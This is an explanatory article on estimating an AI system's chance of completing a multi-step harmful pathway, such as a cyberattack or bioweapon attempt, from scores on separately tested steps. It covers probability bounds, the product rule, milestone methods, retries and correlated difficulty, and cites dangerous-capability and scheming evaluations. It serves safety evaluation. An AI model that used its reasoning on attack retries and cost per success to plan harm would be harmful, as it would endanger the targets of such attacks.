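# Estimating whole-pathway success from scores on component tasks

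## Step scores and the probability of completing a pathway

Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI would require completing a *pathway*, a sequence of steps in which failure at any one step ends the attempt. Evaluators at AI developers, government institutes and specialist firms want to know how likely an AI system, or a person using one, is to complete the whole pathway, but they mostly have scores on *component tasks*, each of which tests one step separately. Engineers faced the same problem long before AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole.

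Evaluators have practical reasons to test steps separately. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that ethics and cost may both rule out running a dangerous pathway from end to end. Evaluators cannot ethically let an amateur try to build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps, so they use proxies, such as a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge. They also have to focus their limited effort on the most informative tests. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note that most threats require several capabilities, and advise testing those that hold attackers back, are hardest, or would let an attack grow in scale.

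In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a standard division of cyberattacks into seven stages, looked for the stages that take attackers the most resources, and chose 50 challenges aimed at those. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. A tally like this helps a defender see where AI might let attackers use fewer resources, but it doesn't give the probability that one attacker gets through all seven stages.

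*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes estimating the probability of completing a pathway by running each task, converting the result into a probability that the model can solve it, and then combining the probabilities. Converting the results and combining the probabilities are both harder than they sound.

### Three probabilities

A system tested separately on each step of a five-step pathway might succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These *step success rates* are marginal probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of success at one step regardless of what happens at the others.

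The *conditional step success rate* is the probability of succeeding at a step given that every earlier step has succeeded. *Pathway success* is the probability that one attempt completes every step. By the definition of conditional probability, pathway success always equals the product of the conditional rates:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

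Component tasks measure the marginal success rate for each step, which can be quite different from the success rate among attempts that have completed the earlier steps. Attempts that complete four steps may not be typical, since the same skill may have helped at each one. A component task also usually starts from a clean state that the evaluator has prepared, while each later step in a real pathway starts from whatever the previous step left behind.

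*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces a harmless test with this second feature. The test has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and every step after the first starts from the AI agent's own earlier code. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model, although models often passed individual steps.

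### What a score of 70% can mean

Suppose the success rate of 0.7 for step three of the example came from a test in which the system solved 70% of the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) write in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, "A benchmark contains tasks, not success probabilities". Each task has its own probability that a particular agent will solve it in one try, and the score estimates only the average of these probabilities. The extremes are that the system solves every task 70% of the time, or that it always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A single run through the test cannot distinguish these two cases, but repeated runs can.

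| Three independent tries at a task | Every task has probability 0.7 | 70% of tasks always solved, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per try | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance that all three succeed | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 0.97 | 0.70 |

Researchers write the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one does as pass@k. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B made three attempts at each of 60 tasks involving simulated customer conversations. It succeeded in 67.2% of attempts and solved 40.0% of tasks all three times. The second figure would have been about 30% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and 67% if each task either always succeeded or always failed. Real systems tend to fall between these two extremes.

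A system's average score does not show how consistently it passes or fails each task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Two models had success rates of 0.589 and 0.594, but the first solved 50.7% of tasks in all three runs and the second only 42.5%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose reporting consistency separately for this reason. Their measure is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. For a score of 70%, it gives 0.16 if every task has a success probability of 0.7, and 1 if the system always passes 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

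The distinction changes what a step score implies about harm. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success against any target, an attacker who keeps trying will soon get past all of them. If attempts always succeed against 70% of targets and never against the rest, retrying doesn't help, and success depends entirely on which target the attacker chooses.

A score of zero needs care too, because one step with a success rate of zero makes the whole pathway look impossible. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. But an agent that solves a task one time in ten still has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing it eight times in a row, so the small agent may well have been able to solve some of those 83 tasks.

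### Attempts and populations

An attempt is a single run through the pathway, starting at the first step, by one system or one person using it, against one target. Evaluators have to decide how many retries, if any, an attempt includes at each step, and the component tasks must allow the same number. A success rate from a task that allowed ten tries should not be used in an estimate for an attacker who gets only one.

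If attempts at the same target are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^k. With *q* = 0.15, ten attempts give about 0.80. The formula needs the *q* of that particular target, and using an average over targets instead can give a result that is far off. If Claude Opus 5.5's average of 18.5% on Multi-step SWE applied equally to every task, the model would solve 56% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but Zeng and colleagues found that it solved 31.9%. The attempts must also be independent. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, reports how often every attempt in a group succeeds, but notes that this rate is a forecast for fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed setup.

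Every probability of success is therefore a probability over some population:

- **Runs.** The system, task and setup stay fixed, and only chance in the system's behavior or its surroundings varies.
- **Tasks or targets.** The probability describes a fresh case from some range of cases. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) varied the records and field values within 33 types of office task, ten versions of each. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7% of the time but handled all ten versions of only 40.6% of the types.
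- **Users.** In a human uplift trial, participants attempt something difficult with an AI system's help, and the success rate describes people like them.
- **Models.** An average over several AI models may describe none of them.

Repeated runs of the same tasks give a more precise estimate of success on those tasks but no information about untested ones, so they cannot make up for testing too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 results as separate evidence about the wider range of tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. The correct figure, which accounts for there being only 20 tasks, was 0.073.

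All the step success rates for a pathway have to refer to the same population. If one rate comes from novices with a chatbot and the next from an autonomous agent, the two rates describe different kinds of attempt, and combining them produces a meaningless number.

### What the five rates allow

Even if the five rates come from the same population, and each step is as hard inside the pathway as in its test, the rates do not determine pathway success. It also depends on how often the successes on different steps occur in the same attempts, which the rates do not measure.

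Step scores alone do not determine the probability of completing a pathway. If 60% of attempts succeed at step four and 50% succeed at step five, the share that succeeds at both can be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It is 50% if every attempt that succeeds at step five also succeeds at step four. It cannot be below 10%, because only 40% of attempts fail at step four, so at least 10% must succeed at both steps. If the steps are independent, the share is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%.

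The same reasoning covers any number of steps. An attempt that completes the pathway has succeeded at every step, including the one with the lowest success rate, so pathway success cannot exceed that rate. For the lower limit, count failures. The share of attempts that fail somewhere is at most the sum of the failure rates, and it reaches this sum when no attempt fails twice. For *n* steps with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, this gives

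max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ pathway success ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

These are the *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. In the example, the upper bound is 0.5. The lower bound is 0, because the formula gives 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 and a probability cannot be negative. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing the pathway is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.151, which lies between the two bounds.

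Both ends are possible. Imagine ten attempts, numbered 1 to 10, in which every step is tried even if an earlier one failed:

| Step | Success rate | Attempts that fail, if failures coincide | Attempts that fail, if failures spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1–4 | 6–9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| **Attempts that complete the pathway** | | **5 of 10** | **0 of 10** |

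An evaluator who saw only the step success rates could not tell these two systems apart, but the conditional rates would distinguish them. In the system whose failures coincide, five of the six attempts that pass step four also pass step five. Its conditional success rate for step five is therefore 0.83, compared with a success rate of 0.5 for that step across all attempts.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply the bounds to chains of AI agents and point out that the lower bound is often useless, because it stays at 0 unless the average step success rate exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, which is 80% for five steps and 90% for ten. The upper bound is more robust. It still holds if a system's earlier mistakes make later steps harder than they were in testing, since pathway success then falls further below it. It can fail if something learned at an early step makes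 a later step easier than it was in testing.

Some analysts report the range of possible results. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes such a method for cases where no model of the dependence is defensible. It keeps what is known about each variable separately and computes the smallest and largest results that any joint behavior would allow. Narrowing the range requires data on which steps succeed together. Using how often each stage and each pair of stages succeeded in a four-stage chain, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee a success rate of at least 0.25. Adding the figures for each group of three stages raised this lower bound to 0.41. Scores from separately run component tasks usually don't show how often steps succeed together.

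Getting a single answer from step scores alone therefore requires an assumption about where in the range the true probability lies, and methods differ in the assumptions they make. The *product rule* multiplies the step success rates as if the steps were independent, which gives 0.151 here. The *weakest-link rule* takes the lowest rate, 0.5, which is the top of the range. Under the *all-must-pass rule*, evaluators judge a system capable of the pathway only if it reaches a set threshold on every step, which gives a verdict rather than a probability. A *fault tree*, called an *attack tree* when the events are an attacker's successes, combines events through AND and OR gates. It can include alternative routes, but it still needs an assumption about how the events at each gate are related. A *Bayesian network* makes that relation explicit by giving each variable a probability that depends on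 other variables, such as the attacker's skill. Constant-failure-rate models use the length of the work instead of a list of steps and assume that each additional minute carries the same risk of failure.

Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which structure suits which AI risk. They write that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, rarely with good reason.

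## Multiplying step probabilities

The simplest way to estimate a whole pathway's success rate from step scores is to multiply them. The exact formula, the *chain rule* of probability, also multiplies one probability per step, but each is the probability that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. The product rule replaces these conditional probabilities with success rates from testing each step separately.

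The difference can be large. Take again the ten attempts whose failures coincide. Nine pass step one, 8 of those 9 pass step two, and then 7 of 8, 6 of 7 and 5 of 6 pass the remaining steps. The chain rule gives

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.5

which is the true share of attempts that complete the pathway. The product rule gives only 0.151 for the same ten attempts.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove that the product rule's error never exceeds the sum of the absolute differences between the conditional and separate rates for each step after the first. This limit is loose in the example, where the differences add up to 0.85 and the error is 0.35. Computing the limit also requires the conditional rates, and an evaluator who had those could use the chain rule instead.

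When every step has the same success rate *p*, the product rule reduces to *p*ⁿ for *n* steps, which falls quickly as *n* grows. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that at 99% per step, the chance of completing every step correctly drops below one half at 69 steps. They call the formula only a baseline, because real agents recover from errors and success at different steps is rarely independent.

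### When the two rules agree

The product rule gives the right answer under four conditions, which together ensure that each separately tested rate equals the conditional rate in the real pathway and that completing the pathway means passing every step on the list.

The steps have to be independent for the product of their probabilities to be accurate, meaning that passing the early steps doesn't change the chance of passing the later ones. If the steps are positively dependent, attempts that pass the early steps do better than average on the later ones, and the product is too low by an amount that depends on how strong the dependence is.

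The component tasks also have to start from the states that real attempts reach, because even small differences in the starting point can change the success rate. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt held nothing about the first, and 57.2% of the time when it included an answer to the first, which was irrelevant to the second. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But an evaluator who measured the success rate on the second problem with one prompt and applied it to the other would have been off by 21 percentage points. Mistakes in earlier steps usually lower the success rate. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers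 inserted wrong earlier answers into a model's history and its accuracy on later steps fell.

The third condition is that an attempt can't recover from a failed step. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent breaks this condition if it retries a failed action or changes its plan, because a failed step then no longer determines the outcome. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with invented numbers. Suppose an agent makes an error at 3% of steps, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent failure at each later step. Without recovery, the agent finishes 100 steps free of error about 5% of the time, as the product rule predicts. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, the figure rises to about 60%.

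Finally, multiplying the probabilities assumes that every step is necessary. Suppose that attempts that fail step four of the example, which has a success rate of 0.6, can try a workaround that succeeds 30% of the time. The chance of getting past step four is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the product rises from 0.151 to 0.181. An evaluator who didn't think of the workaround would report 0.151.

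Positive dependence, recovery and overlooked routes all make the product too low, which is dangerous in a safety assessment because it understates the risk. Messy starting states usually make it too high. These errors can partly cancel, so a product that matches a measured result doesn't prove that the four conditions hold.

### The milestone method

The best-known use of the product in AI safety testing is the *milestone method*, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate success rates on tasks so hard that an agent might never complete one in any affordable number of runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the method and test it. The evaluator divides the task into milestones M₁ to Mₙ, which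 the agent must reach in order, and estimates

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

To measure each factor, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had just reached the previous milestone, runs it several times and counts the successes. The formula has the form of the chain rule, but how closely the measured rates match the true conditional probabilities depends on the starting state. Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a human. Højmark and colleagues instead picked at random from the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone. Their method gives a closer match because the agent continues from the kind of work it would have produced itself, including work that barely passed.

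The method is attractive because its estimates have lower variance than those from end-to-end runs. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 0.1, so the whole task has a success rate of 0.01. Only about 10 of 100 end-to-end runs reach the second milestone, so the evaluator learns little about it. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 runs succeeds, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.0099, about as large as the success rate. Running each milestone 100 times reduces the standard error to 0.0043. Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate never has higher variance than the end-to-end estimate, provided the task really is a series of necessary milestones and each milestone is sampled as many times as the whole task would be.

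They then checked the estimates against end-to-end runs on ten tasks, mostly adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They chose highly sequential tasks, which should favor the method. GPT-4o attempted most of them and GPT-3.5-turbo the easier ones, with 100 end-to-end runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When an end-to-end run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in the right order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten, and the method consistently underestimated it.

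Multiplication worked well when the milestones were the only route. The errors came from the list of milestones, because agents reached correct answers while skipping or reordering them. For a harmful pathway, the outcome is what matters, and an attacker has no reason to follow the evaluator's list. The test covers only ten short tasks and models that are now old, but the bias it showed comes from the method's structure and wouldn't disappear with a stronger model, which may well know more ways around a milestone.

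A second weakness appears when the agent fails at every step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) revisits a four-milestone task from the 2024 paper, on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues combined these results using a Bayesian calculation that treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. From 40 failures, they got an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in one trial. The same kind of calculation applied to ten failed end-to-end runs would give a much looser upper bound of 28%.

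Nearly all of the extra confidence comes from assuming that the four unknown rates are unrelated. If the agent failed at every milestone for the same reason, such as a badly designed tool, a fix for one milestone might fix all four, and the bound would be far too low.

### Retrying a step and retrying the pathway

Evaluators often give a system several tries at each component task and report how often at least one succeeds. Multiplying these best-of-*k* rates overestimates the chance that at least one of *k* tries at the whole pathway succeeds. Suppose a pathway has two independent steps, each with a success rate of 0.3, and the system gets five tries. The chance of passing a given step at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, and multiplying the two gives 0.69. But a single try at the whole pathway has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds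 is 1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for independent steps and independent tries, the product of the steps' best-of-*k* rates always overestimates the best-of-*k* rate for the whole pathway when *k* is 2 or more. The product includes every case in which a single run passes both steps. It also includes cases in which one run passes only the first step and another passes only the second, so no run completes the pathway.

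The error grows with the number of tries and of steps. For two steps with low success rates, the product is too high by a factor of about *k*, and for *n* steps by a factor of about *k*ⁿ⁻¹. It is smaller when the rates are high, as these examples with independent steps show:

| Pathway | Tries | Product of best-of-*k* step rates | Best of *k* for the whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps at 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
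| Two steps at 0.3 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Five steps at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Five steps at 0.3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The higher number is right only when the system can check its work after each step, save what passed, and retry just the step that failed. It then gets five tries at step one and, once past it, five more at step two.

Checks make mistakes, though, and Liu and colleagues work out how much that matters. Suppose that, starting from correct earlier work, the check rejects a new result with probability at most ρ, and that at most a share α of the results it accepts are wrong. With up to *R* tries at each of *N* steps, the chance of completing every step correctly is at least

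[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

The bound doesn't require independent steps, because it uses conditional rates that must hold after any correct history. With a perfect check, ρ = 0.7, *R* = 5 and *N* = 2, the bound is 0.69, as above. More tries shrink ρᴿ but don't reduce α, because the system stops retrying once it accepts a result, even a wrong one. With 100 steps, 12 tries per step and a 50% chance of rejection per try, the bound is above 95% if 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the bound is 36%, and unlimited retries would raise it only to 37%.

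How much progress an agent loses when it fails can matter more than its step scores. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare two extremes for an agent that has a total of *B* attempts at single milestones, each with a small success probability *p*. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it completes all *k* milestones with probability of about *Bp*ᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the probability is about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!. With four milestones, *p* = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the probability is about 1 in 10 billion if the agent restarts after each failure and roughly 4 in a million if it keeps its progress.

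They apply this to the four-milestone task that both Gemini models failed. If the chance of success at each milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, the ten failures per milestone are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent whose failures erase its progress has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. The assumption about real use is strong, and the test gives no evidence for it. It fails if real attempts reach easier states than the prepared ones, or if the agent learns from its failures.

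Retries also change how worrying a low success rate is. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so the cost per success was $224, which many attackers could afford. For a pathway, the expected cost again depends on whether the attacker keeps their progress after a failure. In the five-step example, with independent steps, an attacker who starts over after each failure needs about 23 step attempts on average to finish, while one who keeps all progress needs about 7.5.

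Some attackers can't retry. Irregular notes that a failed attempt against a closely watched target can alert the defenders or permanently close the way in.

Even for a single task, estimating the best-of-*k* rate as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the measured success rate, gives a result that is too low on average. The curve flattens as *p* rises, so underestimating *p* lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this bias in simulations and instead uses an unbiased formula from Chen and colleagues (2021). If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 5, the first method gives 0.83 and the unbiased formula gives 0.92.

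### The multiple-stage fallacy

When nobody can run component tasks, people often estimate the stage probabilities by judgment. Critics say the resulting estimates of overall success are systematically too low, and call the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a chance of at most 50%, and arrived at about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

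One wrong forecast proves little, since unlikely things happen. Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, but criticizes the 50% for the last two stages. If Trump had already got through four stages, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so the later probabilities should have been much higher. The entry argues that people find this adjustment hard even when they know they should make it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

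Another part of the objection is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone reluctant to go above 90% for any stage can give at most 12% to an outcome that requires 20 stages. To reach 90% overall, they would have to put each stage at about 99.5%, which sounds overconfident. A skeptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

Formal methods can have the same fault built in. For tasks that an agent could not solve even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues proposed letting a human expert guide it. At each step the agent suggests several actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and the expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the *i*-th suggestion, the method gives the step a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even the top suggestion gets only 1/2, so ten trivial steps would reduce the estimate to at most 1 in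 1,024. When Højmark and colleagues tested this method on their ten tasks, the estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the true rates.

The Bayesian version of the milestone method has a milder form of the problem. If all success rates are considered equally likely beforehand, a milestone that the agent passes in ten out of ten runs has a posterior mean success rate of 11/12. Multiplying the estimates for ten such milestones gives 0.42, even though the agent passed every milestone in every run.

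Much of the argument about the multiple-stage fallacy concerns a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the case for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into premises, gave each a probability conditional on those before it, and got about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares took a version with three premises, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. Soares thought even this was probably too low, partly because he had not properly corrected for the fallacy.

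Reviewers who rated one premise as likely tended to rate the others as likely too. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises, 13 were positive, which is consistent with a general outlook driving all of a person's answers. But there were few reviewers, and the 15 correlations are not independent of one another. Even a reliable correlation between answers would not show that the product of a reviewer's probabilities is too low.

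A group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the report in 2023. Their combined estimates for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their combined estimate for all six together was 1%. Part of this gap may come from combining people's answers premise by premise. If the same forecasters give high probabilities for every premise, the products of their individual answers are much higher than other forecasters', and multiplying the group's combined answers doesn't reflect this.

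In a discussion of his draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, Carlsmith replied that refusing to divide a claim is also risky because it can hide how many separate things must be true. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, so readers can see whether their answer changes with the number of stages.

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right too, however small. Soares's own 77% is also a product. The objection is to the numbers people put in and the routes they leave out. A measured step score is not affected by people's reluctance to give extreme numbers, but it comes from a separate test and so is not conditional on success at earlier steps. The criticism of Silver's last two stages therefore applies to it in full. Some risk modelers ask experts for probabilities conditional on earlier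 steps, which helps only if the experts can imagine those earlier successes well enough to adjust their estimates.

### How errors in the step rates compound

Even when all the conditions for the product rule hold, the product is uncertain because step scores come from limited samples. If the evaluator runs each of the five steps in the example 20 times, the standard error is about 35% of the product, which gives an estimate of 0.15 ± 0.05. The hardest step, step five, has a success rate of 0.5 and contributes the most variance, at 41%, compared with less than 5% for step one, which has a rate of 0.9. The optimal division of the 100 runs would give step five three times as many as step one, but this would only reduce the standard error from 35% to 33%.

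Random errors partly cancel because some scores are too high and others too low. If ten step rates each have an independent error of about 10%, the error in their product is typically around 32%.

Errors in the same direction compound when the rates are multiplied. If each of ten rates is 10% too high, the product is too high by a factor of 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). If each is 10% too low, the product is too low by a factor of 2.9 (1/0.9¹⁰). With errors of 20%, the factors are 6.2 and 9.3.

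Errors shared across steps are easy to make because evaluators usually test every step with the same setup. A poor prompt, missing tools or too small a budget lowers all the scores together, and a lenient grader raises them all. More runs only make the estimates of these wrong rates more precise. An evaluator who thinks real attackers would have success rates 10% higher than the test setup at every step of a ten-step pathway should multiply the final estimate by about 2.6, because the increases compound.

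## Shared skills and correlated difficulty

Steps often share causes of success and failure. The same skill can help at several steps, and a well-defended target can be hard to get past at every step. For two steps, the product rule's error equals the *covariance* of their outcomes, a measure of how the two vary together.

Let *Y*₁ be 1 if an attempt passes step one and 0 if it fails, and define *Y*₂ in the same way for step two. The average of *Y*₁ over many attempts is the step success rate *p*₁. The product *Y*₁*Y*₂ is 1 only when an attempt passes both steps, so its average is the probability of passing both. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so

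P(both) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₂)

Under positive dependence the covariance is positive, and the product rule's answer is too low by exactly that amount.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If both steps succeed when the same fair coin lands heads, each has a success rate of 0.5 and an attempt passes both half the time. If step one succeeds on heads and step two on tails, each still has a rate of 0.5, but no attempt passes both. The product rule gives 0.25 in both cases.

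They also write the covariance in terms of the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1:

P(both) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Steps four and five of the running example have pass rates of 0.6 and 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 between them raises the chance of passing both from 0.30 to 0.37.

In a long pathway, even a weak correlation can matter a lot. Let *R* be the probability of passing every step before step *k*, and let ρₖ be the correlation between passing step *k* and having passed all the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues show that the conditional rate at step *k* exceeds the separate rate by

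ρₖ √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)) √((1 − *R*)/*R*)

The last factor grows as fewer attempts reach the step. For a step with a success rate of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.1, the conditional rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than the separate rate if 90% of attempts reach it, and 14 points higher if only 10% do.

### Easy and hard targets

Suppose half of all targets are easy and half are hard. An attempt passes each step with probability 0.9 on an easy target and 0.5 on a hard one, and the steps are independent on any one target. A test that samples both kinds equally gives every step an average success rate of 0.7, and the product rule multiplies these averages. The correct calculation multiplies the step rates for each kind of target, then averages the two products. For five steps, this gives (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2 = 0.31.

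| Steps | True pathway success | Product rule | Factor by which the product is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.0008 | 76 |

The gap grows because attempts on hard targets drop out early. After five steps, 95% of the surviving attempts are on easy targets, so the conditional success rate at step six is 0.88. From then on, pathway success falls by little more than 10% with each extra step, while the product keeps falling by 30%.

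These errors come from a correlation of only 0.19 between any two steps (a covariance of 0.04), which few evaluators would notice in a modest sample.

Difficulty has this effect only if the steps share it. If a target's difficulty at one step were unrelated to its difficulty at the others, every step would still have a rate of 0.7 and the product rule would be exact. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether targets that are hard at one step are also hard at the next, not just how much difficulty varies.

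Testing every step on the same set of targets can reveal correlated difficulty. The evaluator multiplies the steps' success rates for each target, then averages the products over all targets. One run of each step per target is enough for an unbiased estimate if the steps' outcomes are independent for any given target. With one run each, the estimate is the share of targets on which every step's test succeeded. The evaluator can't do this calculation if each step is tested on different targets.

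### A shared factor with many levels

Real targets and attackers vary by degrees. A common way to model this gives each attempt a hidden score at every step, made up of a part that all steps share and a part specific to that step. The score at step *i* is √*r* *Z* + √(1 − *r*) *E*ᵢ, where *Z* is the shared part, *E*ᵢ is the specific part, and all of them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The attempt passes the step if its score is above a threshold, which the analyst sets so that a share *p*ᵢ of attempts pass. The number *r* is the *latent correlation* between the hidden scores at any two steps. Averaging over the possible values of *Z* gives

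P(all) = ∫ φ(*z*) ∏ᵢ Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢ) + √*r* *z*)/√(1 − *r*)] d*z*

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The steps are independent given *z*, so the product inside the integral is valid.

The integral has an exact solution when every step has a success rate of 0.5 and *r* is 0.5. An attempt then passes step *i* when *Z* is greater than −*E*ᵢ, and it completes the pathway when *Z* is greater than all *n* values of −*E*ᵢ. *Z* and these *n* values are independent draws from the same distribution, so each of the *n* + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest. The probability of completing the pathway is therefore 1/(*n* + 1). For five steps this is 0.167, compared with 0.031 from the product rule. For twenty steps it is 0.048, compared with about one in a million from the product rule.

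For all five steps of the running example, the latent correlation moves the answer from the product to the lowest step rate:

| Latent correlation *r* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway success | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The normal distribution is an assumption, and it heavily affects the estimate for long pathways. Lin and colleagues point out that correlations between pairs of steps do not determine the chance of passing more than two steps. For example, the normal model with the same values as before, a step rate of 0.5 and a latent correlation of 0.5, can be compared with an equal mixture of two kinds of target, with step rates of 0.79 and 0.21. Both models have the same average rate and the same correlation between any two steps. For five steps, they give similar chances of passing them all, 0.167 for the normal model and 0.153 for the mixture.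 For twenty steps, the chances are 0.048 and 0.004. An evaluator could not tell from data on pairs of steps which model is right, because the models differ in how many targets are very easy.

### Models, targets and runs

Results on different steps can be correlated because models differ in skill, targets differ in difficulty, or some runs go better than others. Analysts often confuse these causes. Which of them matters depends on what varies between the attempts the estimate describes.

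Suppose model A passes each step with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.5, on every target and in every run. Across the two models, the scores on any two steps are perfectly correlated. But within each model's own attempts the steps are independent, so the product rule correctly gives the probability of passing five steps as 0.59 for model A and 0.031 for model B. Raising model A's estimate because of the correlation across models would make it too high.

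Differences in skill matter when a new person or system makes each attempt. In a human uplift trial, a participant who is good at laboratory work may do well at several steps, so the chance that a random participant completes the pathway is higher than the product of the average success rates for each step.

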